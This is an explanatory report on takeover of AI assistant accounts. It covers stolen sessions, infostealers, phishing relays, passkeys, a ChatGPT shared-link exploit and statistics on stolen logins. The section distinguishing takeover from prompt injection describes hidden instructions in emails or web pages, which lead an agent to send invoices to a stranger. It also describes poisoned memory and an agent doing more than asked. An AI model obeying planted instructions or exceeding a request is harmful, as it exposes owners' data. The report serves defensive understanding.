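# Account takeover of AI assistants that hold memory, permissions and a verified identity

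## What an AI assistant account now holds

An account with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT consists of a way to sign in, the records the service keeps about the user, and any permissions the user has given the assistant. Account takeover happens when someone other than the owner gains use of the account through stolen login details, a stolen session or a flaw in the service.

The harm from a takeover depends on what the account contains. A few years ago, that was little more than chats and a subscription. An intruder could run up usage on the victim's plan and read the chats, which was already a serious harm because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. The intruder could do almost nothing outside the chat window.

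ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). An account can now store facts about its owner from one conversation to the next, read and send email, pay by card, and run an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) while the owner sleeps, though not every plan or country has all of these features. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) justifies optional stronger protections partly on the ground that an account can become central to a person's connected tools.

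### Dots and Muse

The clearest example is the dot, an always-on agent inside ChatGPT that OpenAI launched at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot works on its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can also work directly on its owner's laptop. Owners message or call it in ChatGPT, or reach it through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. At first, personal accounts needed the $100-a-month Pro plan. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI opened dots to the $20 Plus plan and made them available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

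Dots appeal to people because they handle dull household jobs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the owner bought it. The dot finds the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. To do that, it needs some record of the purchase and a way to contact the shop, and it has to keep running when nobody is chatting with it. An intruder would want the same access that makes the dot useful.

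Voorhees (2026) set up a dot in the week of the launch and reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that it starts with only a virtual Linux computer, then requests each further tool when a task calls for it. Voorhees liked this pacing, and it is a sensible default. But access builds up through small approvals that are each reasonable at the time, and few owners will remember everything they have approved. Anyone who takes over the account gets all of that access.

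Meta's rival agent, Muse, came out in the United States three weeks earlier, on 8 September. It also runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and most uses are free, with subscriptions for heavier users. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, judged that Muse is enough for people who only want an agent to watch eBay listings or flag missed emails, and that a dot makes more sense for people who already work in ChatGPT, because it can use what ChatGPT has stored about that work. Both approaches have security drawbacks, because a free agent gives standing access to many people who would never pay for it, and an agent that draws on years of existing chats puts more information behind a single login.

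### The parts of an account

People usually sign in to ChatGPT with a password, or with a phone number if they signed up with only that. OpenAI sometimes also requires a one-time code or a response to a prompt on the owner's phone. An attacker who controls the owner's email or phone number may be able to get in through account recovery, so Advanced Account Security turns off recovery by email and text message, along with the password. It uses passkeys (key pairs whose private half never goes to the website) and physical security keys instead.

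**Active sessions.** After a user signs in, the service gives the browser a session token, a secret usually stored in a cookie. The browser sends the token with each later request to show that the user has already signed in. Each phone or laptop has its own token. A thief who copies one, for example with malware on the owner's computer, may not need the password or the sign-in code. Owners can review and end their active sessions, and Advanced Account Security shortens sessions so that a stolen token is useful for less time.

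A ChatGPT dot has its own browser on OpenAI's computers. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security news site's article on OpenAI's help pages, reports that one approved login to a website lasts until that site's session expires. One ChatGPT session can therefore give access to live sessions on several other websites.

**Chat history and memory.** Persistent memory is information that an assistant stores in one conversation and uses in later ones. According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can include past chats, saved memories, the owner's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat may not delete the memory that came from it. The summary that owners can open is high-level and may omit things.

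A dot's memory is even harder to inspect. A dot and ChatGPT share memories, but owners currently cannot view, delete or directly edit an individual dot memory. Switching off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not erase what the dot already has. After a takeover, an owner therefore has no complete list of what the intruder could have read or may have added.

A connector is a link that lets an assistant use another service, such as mail or a code repository, on the account owner's behalf. The owner agrees once, the other service records the permission, and from then on the assistant can act there without the owner's password. OpenAI warns in its help pages that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT neither disconnects the app nor revokes access the owner has already granted, and that restricting live actions does not necessarily limit what the assistant can retrieve from data it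 has already synced. An owner who restricts the mail connector may therefore reasonably but wrongly believe that the assistant can no longer reach the mail.

**Stored payment methods.** ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026 for American subscribers, lets an agent pay without access to the card number. A payment token replaces the card details, and the owner reviews the items and total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Steele reported that the aim is to give agents more control eventually.

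**Scheduled and standing tasks.** The dot's profile lists what it is working on, what it is monitoring in the background and what it has finished, and the owner can remove tasks there. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, classes the conditions that trigger an agent as part of its stored state, alongside memories, permissions and credentials. It defines an agent as always-on if what it stored earlier can shape or authorise what it does next, even if it doesn't run continuously. An intruder who can write to that store can influence the agent's behaviour without being present.

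**Identity checks.** An account can also serve as evidence of who its owner is. Dots, for example, are only for adults. A stronger example is Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme through which OpenAI gives "verified defenders", people who work on protecting computer systems, more capable and more permissive models. Since 1 June 2026, individual members who use the most permissive of these models have had to switch on Advanced Account Security. This makes sense because OpenAI checked the member, but anyone signed in to the account can use the model.

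### Takeover, prompt injection and misbehaviour

If an owner discovers that a dot has emailed a folder of client invoices to a stranger, at least three different things could have happened. The sent-mail folder would look the same in each case.

The stranger may have taken over the account and told the dot to send them. It may instead have been prompt injection, in which the owner is signed in as normal and the dot reads a web page or email containing hidden instructions, then follows them as if the owner had given them. The attacker only has to put text where the dot will read it, without breaking into the account. OpenAI lists its defences against prompt injection but concedes that they "do not eliminate it". There may also have been no attacker. The owner may have made a vague request, and the dot chose the wrong folder or recipient, or did more than it was asked. OpenAI tells users to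 review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

People confuse account takeover, prompt injection and model error because all three end with an assistant doing something its owner did not want, but they need different fixes. Ending every session removes an intruder but does nothing about a malicious email still in the inbox. A better-behaved model makes fewer mistakes, and perhaps follows fewer hidden instructions, but it will still carry out an intruder's ordinary requests as it would the owner's.

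Takeover differs from the other two cases because the service treats the intruder as the user. In those cases, what the assistant is about to do differs from what the signed-in person asked for, and most safeguards on agents work by detecting that difference. Software can compare the planned action with the request, or the assistant can stop and ask the person at the screen. In a takeover, the action matches the request because the intruder asked for the invoices, and the intruder also approves the confirmation.

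An intruder also gets access to the assistant's settings. A careful owner might set a Dot's website access to "Always ask", but someone signed in as the owner can presumably change it to "Always allow". OpenAI requires the user to complete the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, by hand. This rule is a strong defense against instructions hidden in a web page, but an intruder signed in as the user can complete the action.

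After a takeover, an assistant may still refuse requests that would be harmful from anyone, but "find my invoices and send them to this address" doesn't look harmful. Checks that the owner is present protect better than checks for a valid session alone, and the Wallet's fingerprint or face check appears to test for presence. How much protection it gives depends on whether the service ties the check to a device the owner registered beforehand. Otherwise, an intruder could pass it with their own face on their own phone.

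An account takeover can also lead to something very like a prompt injection later. Ding and colleagues point out that poisoned memory (false facts or instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's memory) can activate long after the attacker's session has ended. This can happen while the owner is signed in, even if the password has been changed and the list of sessions shows nothing odd.

### A formula for the expected loss

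It helps to have one expression in which to put all of this:

L = p × (D + h·t + R)

L is the expected loss from takeover over a period such as a year, and p is the chance that a takeover succeeds in that period. D is the harm from data the intruder reads, which comes early and cannot be undone. The intruder's actions, such as sending emails, making purchases and deleting files, cause harm at a rate of h per hour. The intruder has access for t hours, so the total harm from actions is h·t. R is the harm that continues after the owner regains control, for example from a planted memory or a standing task that nobody removed.

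For an old-fashioned chat account, h and R are close to zero, so the formula is roughly p × D. Connectors raise D, because there is more to read, and they also raise h. Memory and standing tasks make R large enough to include.

The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the terms behave.

| Case (invented figures) | p per year | D | h per hour | t | R | L per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
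| Chats only | 2% | $1,000 | $0 | 24 h | $0 | $20 |
| Memory, connectors and a dot | 2% | $3,000 | $200 | 24 h | $1,500 | $186 |
| The same, intruder out in 2 hours | 2% | $3,000 | $200 | 2 h | $1,500 | $98 |
| The same as the second case, takeover half as likely | 1% | $3,000 | $200 | 24 h | $1,500 | $93 |

In the second case, a successful takeover does 3,000 + 200 × 24 + 1,500 = $9,300 of harm, and 2% of that is $186. At these figures, removing the intruder in two hours instead of a day is worth nearly as much as halving the chance of a break-in. Fast removal would be worth far less if h, the hourly harm, were smaller, and an owner who has connected nothing to the assistant should spend the effort on sign-in security.

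One weakness of the formula is that it gives only an average. In the second case the average loss is $186, but 98 owners in a hundred lose nothing and the other two lose $9,300 each. The formula also requires every loss to be measured in one unit, which works for a fraudulent purchase but not for the exposure of a journalist's sources.

More seriously, the terms are not independent. Attackers prefer valuable accounts, so p probably rises with D and h. An intruder who has read the mail knows whom to deceive and how the owner writes, so D raises h. An intruder who stays longer has more time to plant things, so R grows with t. Shorter sessions cut t, and they also cut p because some stolen tokens will expire before anyone uses them. The table changes one term and holds the others fixed, so its effect sizes will be somewhat wrong.

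R is also the least researched term. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents that keep state, a sample they describe as a scoped map rather than a census. They found more work on how agents accumulate and retrieve that state than on how to govern, repair or relinquish it.

The probability of takeover, p, multiplies every other term but is poorly measured. Counting the passwords for sale on criminal markets doesn't give the number of takeovers, because a password for sale may not have been used yet and one stolen login may lead to several takeovers. Owners can report only the intrusions they notice. The provider sees more, but a competent intruder with a valid session looks much like the customer.

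## How attackers get into assistant accounts

Criminals have been buying and reselling stolen ChatGPT logins since the service became popular in late 2022, as Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike recalls in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026). An intruder gets in by learning the owner's password, copying a session the owner has already opened, or exploiting a flaw in the service. Owners can guard against password theft with good habits and against most session theft by keeping malware off their computers, but they can do very little about flaws in the service.

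### Reused and phished passwords

The easiest attack, credential stuffing, needs no contact with the victim. The attacker's software takes pairs of email addresses and passwords leaked from one website and tries them on another. This works because people reuse passwords. SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) reports that 7 in 10 consumers and 4 in 10 corporate users have reused an exposed password. SpyCloud collects stolen data from criminal sources and sells protection based on it. In its collection, 63% of exposed consumer logins included the password in readable form, so an attacker wouldn't need to crack it. Someone can lose a ChatGPT account because a shopping site leaked the same password years ago. A second factor, such as a one-time code, usually stops this attack, because the leaked pair doesn't include the code.

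In phishing, attackers ask the victim for whatever they are missing. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Fake OpenAI Billing Emails Target ChatGPT Users in Credential Harvesting Phishing Scam* that the email security company Cofense had found messages posing as OpenAI billing notices, which tried to collect ChatGPT logins and payment details. The disguise is plausible because millions of subscribers expect a billing notice every month.

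Phishing that only collects passwords fails against an account with a second factor. Newer phishing kits get around this with a relay, a server that passes messages between the victim and the real site. The victim follows a link to the relay and enters the password and one-time code, and the real site issues a session token. The relay keeps a copy of the token, which lets the attacker into the account. SpyCloud describes one such kit, Tycoon 2FA, which criminals rented by subscription, and estimates that about 80% of the kit's victims were business users. Passkeys defeat the relay because they work only on the real site.

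### Why a copied session skips the password and the code

A website receives each click as a separate request and has to establish every time who sent it. Asking for a password on every click would be unbearable, so the service checks the user once and then relies on the session token:

1. The owner enters the password and the one-time code, and the service checks them.
2. The service sends the browser a token, which the browser attaches to every later request.
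3. Malware on the computer copies the token and sends it to a criminal.
4. The criminal loads the token into another browser and visits the site. The service finds a valid token on the request and shows the owner's account.

The service asks for the password and the code only at step 1, so a criminal who starts at step 4 needs neither. The second factor worked as designed by confirming that the owner signed in, but it doesn't check who sends later requests.

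Changing the password may not help either, because some services leave existing sessions open afterward. Short-lived tokens help less than they seem to. Researchers at Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, found that most of the stolen tokens of one common type lasted only minutes to an hour. But a browser usually also holds a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new short-lived ones. Browsers hide refresh tokens from scripts on web pages, but malware on the computer can still read them.

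The malware that does this is called an infostealer, and it usually arrives inside something the victim wanted. Okta's researchers traced one infection in Israel to a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The stolen files included the owner's ChatGPT session data. Attackers also use AI products as bait. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company ANY.RUN of 1,258 suspicious files and links that its users had submitted for testing. Attackers were using fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides to steal company logins and browser sessions. The 1,258 submissions are evidence that the method is in use, but they are not a count of victims.

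Antivirus software is only a partial defence. SpyCloud found that 40% of the infections it studied in 2025 were on machines with antivirus or similar tools installed. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all computers have such tools. If that share is well above 40%, the tools are preventing many infections.

An infostealer copies everything it can find on a computer. The stolen data from one computer is called a "log", and criminals sell logs in bulk. *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026), by SOCRadar, another seller of threat monitoring, explains that buyers filter logs by website, country or type of login, so the targeting happens after the theft. In December 2025 the security company eSentire saw logs containing ChatGPT or OpenAI logins on sale for $10 each. Okta's researchers saw software with a menu that let the user pick out session tokens for AI services.

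Someone who buys a stolen session token still has to use it without being detected. Services look for signs of a hijacked session, such as a user who appears in Lisbon ten minutes after being in Toronto. Criminals evade these checks with "anti-detect" browsers, which are built to load stolen session data without triggering them, and with proxies that hide their location. A company can block most of this by accepting connections only from its own network, but someone using Claude at home generally can't. Google began encrypting sensitive browser data in 2024, but malware developers quickly found ways around it. Some browsers now support sessions tied to a single device, though each website has to adopt them.

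### The August 2026 attack on Claude accounts

In late August 2026, some users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, were signed out and found their saved cards gone. Anthropic told them by email that infostealers on their computers had copied their Claude sessions (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). It named five malware families on Windows (Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed) and one, Atomic Stealer, on a small number of Macs.

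Besides Claude sessions, the malware had copied saved passwords, browser login cookies and credentials for other programs. The infections were probably not new. Anthropic told users that their computers might have been infected "for some time", and that someone had only now "started picking the Claude sessions out of what it collected" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*). An owner could therefore have picked up the malware in spring, noticed nothing, and lost the use of a Claude account in August.

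The intruder used the sessions to consume the victims' paid Claude allowance. Some owners saw their usage limits apparently refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that subscribers can buy credits to use beyond their plan's limit and turn on automatic top-ups for when the balance runs low. An intruder in an account with top-ups turned on could use up the plan's allowance and the credits, then trigger further purchases on the owner's card.

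Anthropic detected the activity on its own systems and ended the affected sessions, which made the stolen tokens useless. It removed saved cards so that nobody could charge them, and refunded the Claude charges it identified as unauthorised. According to Kovacs in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*, the company said it might sign users out again if it saw further misuse. That was a reasonable precaution, because the malware was still on the computers and could steal the next session as soon as the owner signed back in. For the same reason, Anthropic told users to clean their computers before doing anything else.

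Anthropic also said it had no reason to think the malware was related to Claude. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the outside evidence supports it. The malware families are general-purpose, and one victim traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum. Okta's researchers had already found 561 distinct Anthropic session tokens in an ordinary batch of logs that someone posted free on Telegram on 2 August, a few weeks before the emails went out. Nobody has shown that the intruder used that batch.

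The provider does control when a token expires, though. In Okta's batch, 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not reached their expiry date. An earlier date would have left the criminals with fewer usable sessions, but honest users would have had to sign in more often.

Anthropic caught this intruder because of the heavy usage. If the intruder had only opened each account once and read the chats, usage would barely have risen. The refunds covered the intruder's spending but could not restore the privacy of any chats the intruder read.

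### A shared link that took over the reader's session

In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT that let them use its ordinary sharing feature for an attack, which *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes. The attacker publishes a conversation and sends someone the link. When that person opens it while signed in to ChatGPT, the attacker's code runs in their session. A strong password or a clean computer would not have helped.

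ChatGPT can display code as a small working web page, called a Preview. Because anyone could have written that code, ChatGPT runs it in a restricted frame at a different web address. This was supposed to protect the account, since the browser stops the frame from reading the signed-in page around it.

Browsers let frames exchange messages, which is safe as long as the receiver checks who sent each one. ChatGPT's interactive graphs used MathLive, a mathematics library that accepted messages changing the layout of its on-screen keyboard without checking the sender. The researchers put a graph and a Preview in the same conversation. The graph loaded the library into the main page. The Preview then sent the library a new keyboard layout containing the attacker's web content, which the library inserted into the main page, outside the restricted frame.

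The last barrier was a list of sites from which ChatGPT's page may load scripts. YouTube was on the list, and the researchers found a way to make a YouTube service return their own code as a script. The browser then treated the code as part of chatgpt.com.

The separation between untrusted content and the signed-in page failed because a trusted component on the signed-in side accepted instructions from anyone. The frame itself was not breached. Graphs and Previews each looked harmless alone, so a reviewer who tested them separately would probably have passed both.

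The first working version was much less dangerous because the victim had to connect or call up an app that the researchers controlled. The final version needed only a public link, though in its most reliable form the victim also had to click the Preview button once. In another form the Preview opened by itself, and the researchers reproduced this three times in a separate account.

The researchers confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, open a private one and send its contents to an outside server. They also say it could take any action on chatgpt.com as the victim, including changing the account. This seems right, since the code could call the same internal services as the signed-in page, but they specifically report testing only the reading of private chats. It was a research demonstration, and Goyal's account describes no criminal use.

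OpenAI classed the report as P1, a high-priority rating, and fixed the flaw on 26 October, two days before Parameter published. It paid a $5,000 reward, which the software developer Simon Willison thought "a bit cheap" for something this serious (Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*). Willison has a point, because the attack needed no malware or password, and people open links to shared ChatGPT conversations without hesitation.

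The Hacker News (2026) reported in September that researchers at the security firm Hacktron had combined two flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' accounts. SecurityWeek described a similar pair of flaws from before OpenAI had a reward programme, in which a forged link could cause a victim's ChatGPT data to be stored where an attacker could read it.

An assistant is hard to protect from such flaws because it displays code and files from strangers on the same screen as the owner's private chats, and providers keep adding features that show more kinds of content. But the provider can repair a flaw for everyone at once, which nobody can do for infected computers.

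### What the counts of stolen logins measure

Several security companies have published large counts of stolen AI logins. The counts differ mostly because the companies counted different things.

SC Media reported that Group-IB found at least 225,000 sets of OpenAI credentials for sale between January and October 2023. IT Brew (2026) reported IBM's finding that infostealers took 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025, and SOCRadar counted more than 3.1 million records for OpenAI in the same year. *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* (Antipov, 2026) and *Hackers agora miram roubo de contas de IA para acessar dados sensíveis* (Fischer, 2026) both describe a second SOCRadar study, published in September 2026, which looked at companies. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026) is relevant, though not specifically about AI accounts, because many employees reach their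 AI tools through the company's central sign-in, so a thief with that login may also get the assistant.

| Publisher | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Chatbot logins on underground markets, 2025 | 300,000 for ChatGPT |
| SOCRadar, July 2026 | Infostealer logs from 2025, filtered by website | 3.1 million records for OpenAI; 204,000 for the coding platform Replit |
| SOCRadar, September 2026 | Over 1 million AI-related records covering more than 80,000 company domains; a closer look at 482 large companies | 358 of the 482 had OpenAI records; 5,434 records tied to about 1,500 work email addresses |
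| SpyCloud | Data recovered from criminal sources in 2025 | 6.2 million logins or authentication cookies for AI tools |
| Flare | 18.7 million infostealer logs, January to November 2025 | 2.05 million with company sign-in credentials; 1.17 million with session cookies as well |
| Okta | 5,871 infected machines in one free batch, August 2026 | 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of them unexpired; 24 working keys for AI services |

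Counts of stolen records can overstate the number of stolen accounts. SOCRadar's July data came from about 704,000 infected machines, with an average of more than four OpenAI records per machine. Some people have several accounts, but many of these records are probably repeats. SpyCloud reports that criminals repackage old logs as new lists. In a sample of such lists, 51% of the records matched infostealer logs that SpyCloud already had.

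A stolen login may also no longer work. According to the recommendations in IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), the chatbot credentials IBM observed "were no longer valid". Others repeat the 300,000 figure without this qualification. The figure shows that infostealers reached a great many ChatGPT users, but not how many accounts an intruder could have opened when IBM observed the credentials.

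Okta's sample comes closer to measuring what a thief could use, because the researchers checked expiry dates and tested for working keys. But a service can cancel a token before its expiry date, and sellers give logs away to attract subscribers, so a free batch may well be worse than what paying customers get. Okta also concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens. That is true only if one counts Google's general sign-in, which was on 4,144 of the machines and gives access to Gmail and Google's other services as well as its AI. Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, about 7%.

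SOCRadar found OpenAI records for 358 of the 482 companies it selected for closer study, or 74%, but it chose large companies, so the result can't be generalized to all companies. An employee may have used a work email address on an infected home computer while the company's own network was untouched, so 80,000 domains don't mean 80,000 break-ins. OpenAI made up about 90% of the records in the sample. SOCRadar attributes this to the number of people who use ChatGPT, including staff who open work accounts without telling the company, and not to any weakness in the product.

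If each of the 3.1 million records in SOCRadar's data were a separate account, about 0.26% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have been exposed over a year. This is a rough estimate of the odds for one owner. The share of accounts actually taken over could be lower because some records are repeats or dead logins, or higher because SOCRadar didn't see every log and its study didn't try to measure phishing or reused passwords. Vendors also disagree about the total number of infections. SpyCloud recovered 13.2 million infostealer logs from 2025, while Flare analysed 18.7 million from eleven months of that year.

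All five companies sell products or services that address the problem they measure, whether monitoring of criminal markets, identity protection, or software that detects hijacked sessions. I would not call their figures false for that reason, and IBM and SpyCloud both published caveats that weaken their headline claims. But the incentive affects which numbers they feature. SpyCloud opens its report by saying that criminals have more than 65 billion "opportunities to attack", which is its count of every identity record it holds, many of them old. Flare (2026) led its announcement with a forecast that one in five infections could expose company credentials, although the measured rate late in 2025 was about 14 to 16%.

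Changes over time within one company's data are more trustworthy, because the method stays roughly the same. SOCRadar's quarterly count for AI and developer platforms fell from 953,000 in early 2025 to 553,000 in the third quarter, after police and their partners disrupted Lumma, then the most widely used infostealer. The disruption clearly had an effect for some months, but the count was back up to 857,000 by the fourth quarter.

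### Losses reported to the FBI

American figures for account takeover are better in one respect, because they come from people who say they lost something. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025 and losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint.

This figure does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude accounts. The annual report links the total to an FBI warning, *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), which defines the crime as unauthorised access to an online bank or other financial account, a payroll account or a health savings account. Typically, a caller poses as bank staff, persuades the victim to share a one-time code and wires the money away. The annual report also has a category for AI-related crimes, with 22,364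 complaints, but it covers criminals' use of AI, not the theft of AI accounts.

In its November 2025 warning, the FBI counted more than 5,100 complaints, more than its later total for the whole year, but reported a smaller loss of $262 million. The bureau may have re-sorted the complaints before publishing the annual figures. Both loss figures are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the counts include only people who noticed and complained.

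Infostealer victims seldom file complaints. The centre received 893 complaints about malware in 2025, while SpyCloud recovered logs from 13.2 million infections worldwide. The two numbers cover different populations, but the gap is so wide that complaints must miss nearly all infections. People soon notice an emptied bank account, but they may never find out that a stranger has read their chats.

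### What thieves did with the accounts

In the cases that companies have described publicly, criminals mostly wanted the computing power. Frontier models are expensive, and a stolen account or key lets criminals use them at someone else's expense. The Claude intruder did this with subscriptions. Others use API keys, the secrets that let a program use a provider's models directly. CrowdStrike saw one criminal group send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a company's AI account.

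Okta lists recent bills of nearly $1 million for one organisation, $600,000 in credits for a company that tests AI, and $25,000 for a software architect. A subscription limits how much an intruder can use in a day unless the owner has turned on extra credits, but a key has no limit unless the owner sets one.

Some thieves resell the access. eSentire found a seller offering use of a ChatGPT Plus account for $6.99 a month, with a month's warranty, when a subscription cost $20. The advertisement said the buyer would share the account with its original owner. The seller claimed to have sold access to 168 Plus accounts, but nobody can check this. Alexander Feick of eSentire believes buyers treat such accounts as disposable because the provider will shut them down once it notices they are being used to produce phishing emails or malware.

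Cheap AI access doesn't always come from stolen accounts, so a thriving market in it doesn't prove an equally large number of takeovers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts of 70% to 90% on criminal and grey markets, and distinguished takeover from a scheme in which sellers register fake accounts in bulk to collect free credits. One such service, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users and ran on bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business. eSentire thinks some of the ChatGPT sellers probably bought subscriptions with stolen cards.

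A stolen account also helps attackers avoid detection, because malicious requests are hard to pick out among an employee's ordinary ones. eSentire warns that a business might take months to notice the extra usage. An individual who watches the bill would probably notice sooner.

Far less is known about thieves who want what is inside the account, though security companies expect them. Feick points out that a heavy user's login can expose years of prompts, files and links to other services, and Ryan Anschutz of IBM told IT Brew that an intruder could monitor an employee's chats and learn what the company is developing. Neither warning comes with a documented victim.

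Attackers may sell computing power because it is easier than exploiting stolen chats. Any account's allowance will do and nobody has to read anything, whereas making money from a stranger's chats takes work for each victim. That work is shrinking, because a criminal can have a model do the reading. Theft of information may also be common already but go unnoticed, because copied conversations don't show up on a usage meter the way a stolen allowance does. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and I would give some weight to both.

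## What phishing-resistant sign-in stops and what it misses

Passkeys stop attacks that rely on reused passwords or relayed codes because the owner never types a secret that a criminal could use. They don't stop malware from copying a session token after sign-in, and they lose much of their value if the service still accepts a password instead.

### How a passkey sign-in works

A passkey is a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The device signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. Working out the private key from the public one isn't practical.

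1. **Registration.** The owner signs in to ChatGPT and chooses to add a passkey. The device creates the two keys, files the private one under the site's name and sends the public one to OpenAI.
2. **Challenge.** At the next sign-in, the site sends the browser a random number that it has not used before.
3. **Signature.** The browser looks for a passkey filed under the name of the site it is connected to. The owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the site's address.
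4. **Check.** The site uses the public key to verify the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own. If everything matches, it issues a session token.

A criminal who records the signature gains nothing, because the next challenge will be different. Stealing the site's list of public keys doesn't help either, since a public key can check signatures but can't make them. The fingerprint only unlocks the key and stays on the device.

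Steps 3 and 4 protect against phishing. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken's *What is a Passkey?* explains that the browser and operating system enforce the match between passkey and site, so the owner doesn't have to notice a misspelt address. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guideline from NIST, the American standards agency, requires phishing-resistant methods to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in.

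### One fake site, two outcomes

Suppose an owner gets an email saying that a ChatGPT payment has failed. The link leads to chatgpt-billing.example, which a criminal has set up to relay everything to the real site. If the owner uses a password and a code, the attack goes like this:

1. The owner types the password into the fake page, and the relay enters it at chatgpt.com.
2. The real site asks for a code. The fake page shows the same request.
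3. The owner reads six digits from an authenticator app and types them in. The relay passes them on within seconds, while they are still valid.
4. The real site accepts the code and gives the relay a session token.

A six-digit sign-in code doesn't record where the owner typed it. According to NIST, typing a code by hand does not tie it to the session that the service is checking, so an impostor can pass it on. Making the code longer or having it expire sooner wouldn't change this, unless it expired before the owner could type it.

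If the owner uses a passkey, the relay can still open chatgpt.com, receive a real challenge and forward it to the owner's browser. But the browser is connected to chatgpt-billing.example. It has no passkey for that name, and it blocks the page from requesting the chatgpt.com passkey. The relay gets no signature to forward, even if the owner believes the email. If a faulty browser did sign the challenge, the signed response would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it.

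The criminal can still try to talk the owner out of using the passkey. The fake page might say that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password. This can work only if the real site still accepts passwords.

### Measurements from Google and Microsoft

When Google finds a sign-in suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, it asks for further proof. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how well this worked against real criminals. They took records of accounts that criminals had targeted and matched them with Google sign-ins from February to May 2018. The matches included 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had singled out particular people. For each kind of proof, the share blocked is the fraction of challenges that the attackers did not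 pass.

| Extra proof | Bots blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | too few cases |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% | 10% | too few cases |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | both of 2 attempts |

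Even a weak extra check stopped bots, though some of them may only have been testing whether passwords worked. Phishers were harder to stop because they could ask the victim for whatever Google would ask for at sign-in. Asking for the last sign-in location blocked almost none of them. The phone prompt probably did better than the text message because it showed the device and location of whoever was signing in, which gave a deceived owner a last chance to refuse.

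*New research*, Google's own summary of the study (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), correctly reported that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. But the margin of error against phishers was 28 percentage points, which suggests the result rests on only a dozen or so cases. How the keys work is a much better reason to trust them than this sample.

Microsoft's study covered work accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, started from accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and scaled the confirmed break-ins up to all its active work accounts. They estimated that intruders got into 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of accounts with one. They calculated the reduction in risk in the way that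 researchers calculate a vaccine's effectiveness:

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

A separate sample is a harder test of the second factor, because the attackers in it already had the right password. It consists of 7,861 accounts that attackers had tried to enter, all with leaked passwords and a second factor. The second factor stopped 98.56% of these attacks, and about 113 got through. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%. The paper describes text messages as 40.8% less effective, but it would be clearer to say that the app let through about 41% fewer attacks and that both stopped more than 98%.

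These figures overstate how well codes work, for at least two reasons. Organisations that require a second factor probably take other precautions as well, so the second factor gets credit for their effects too. The study also counts only break-ins among accounts that had already looked suspicious, so it may miss a criminal who replays a copied session from a plausible location.

Both studies are also old. Only 4% of the phishers Google studied got past a text-message code in 2018. Criminals can now rent relay kits by subscription, so that share is probably much higher now.

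### Evidence and rules from 2025 and 2026

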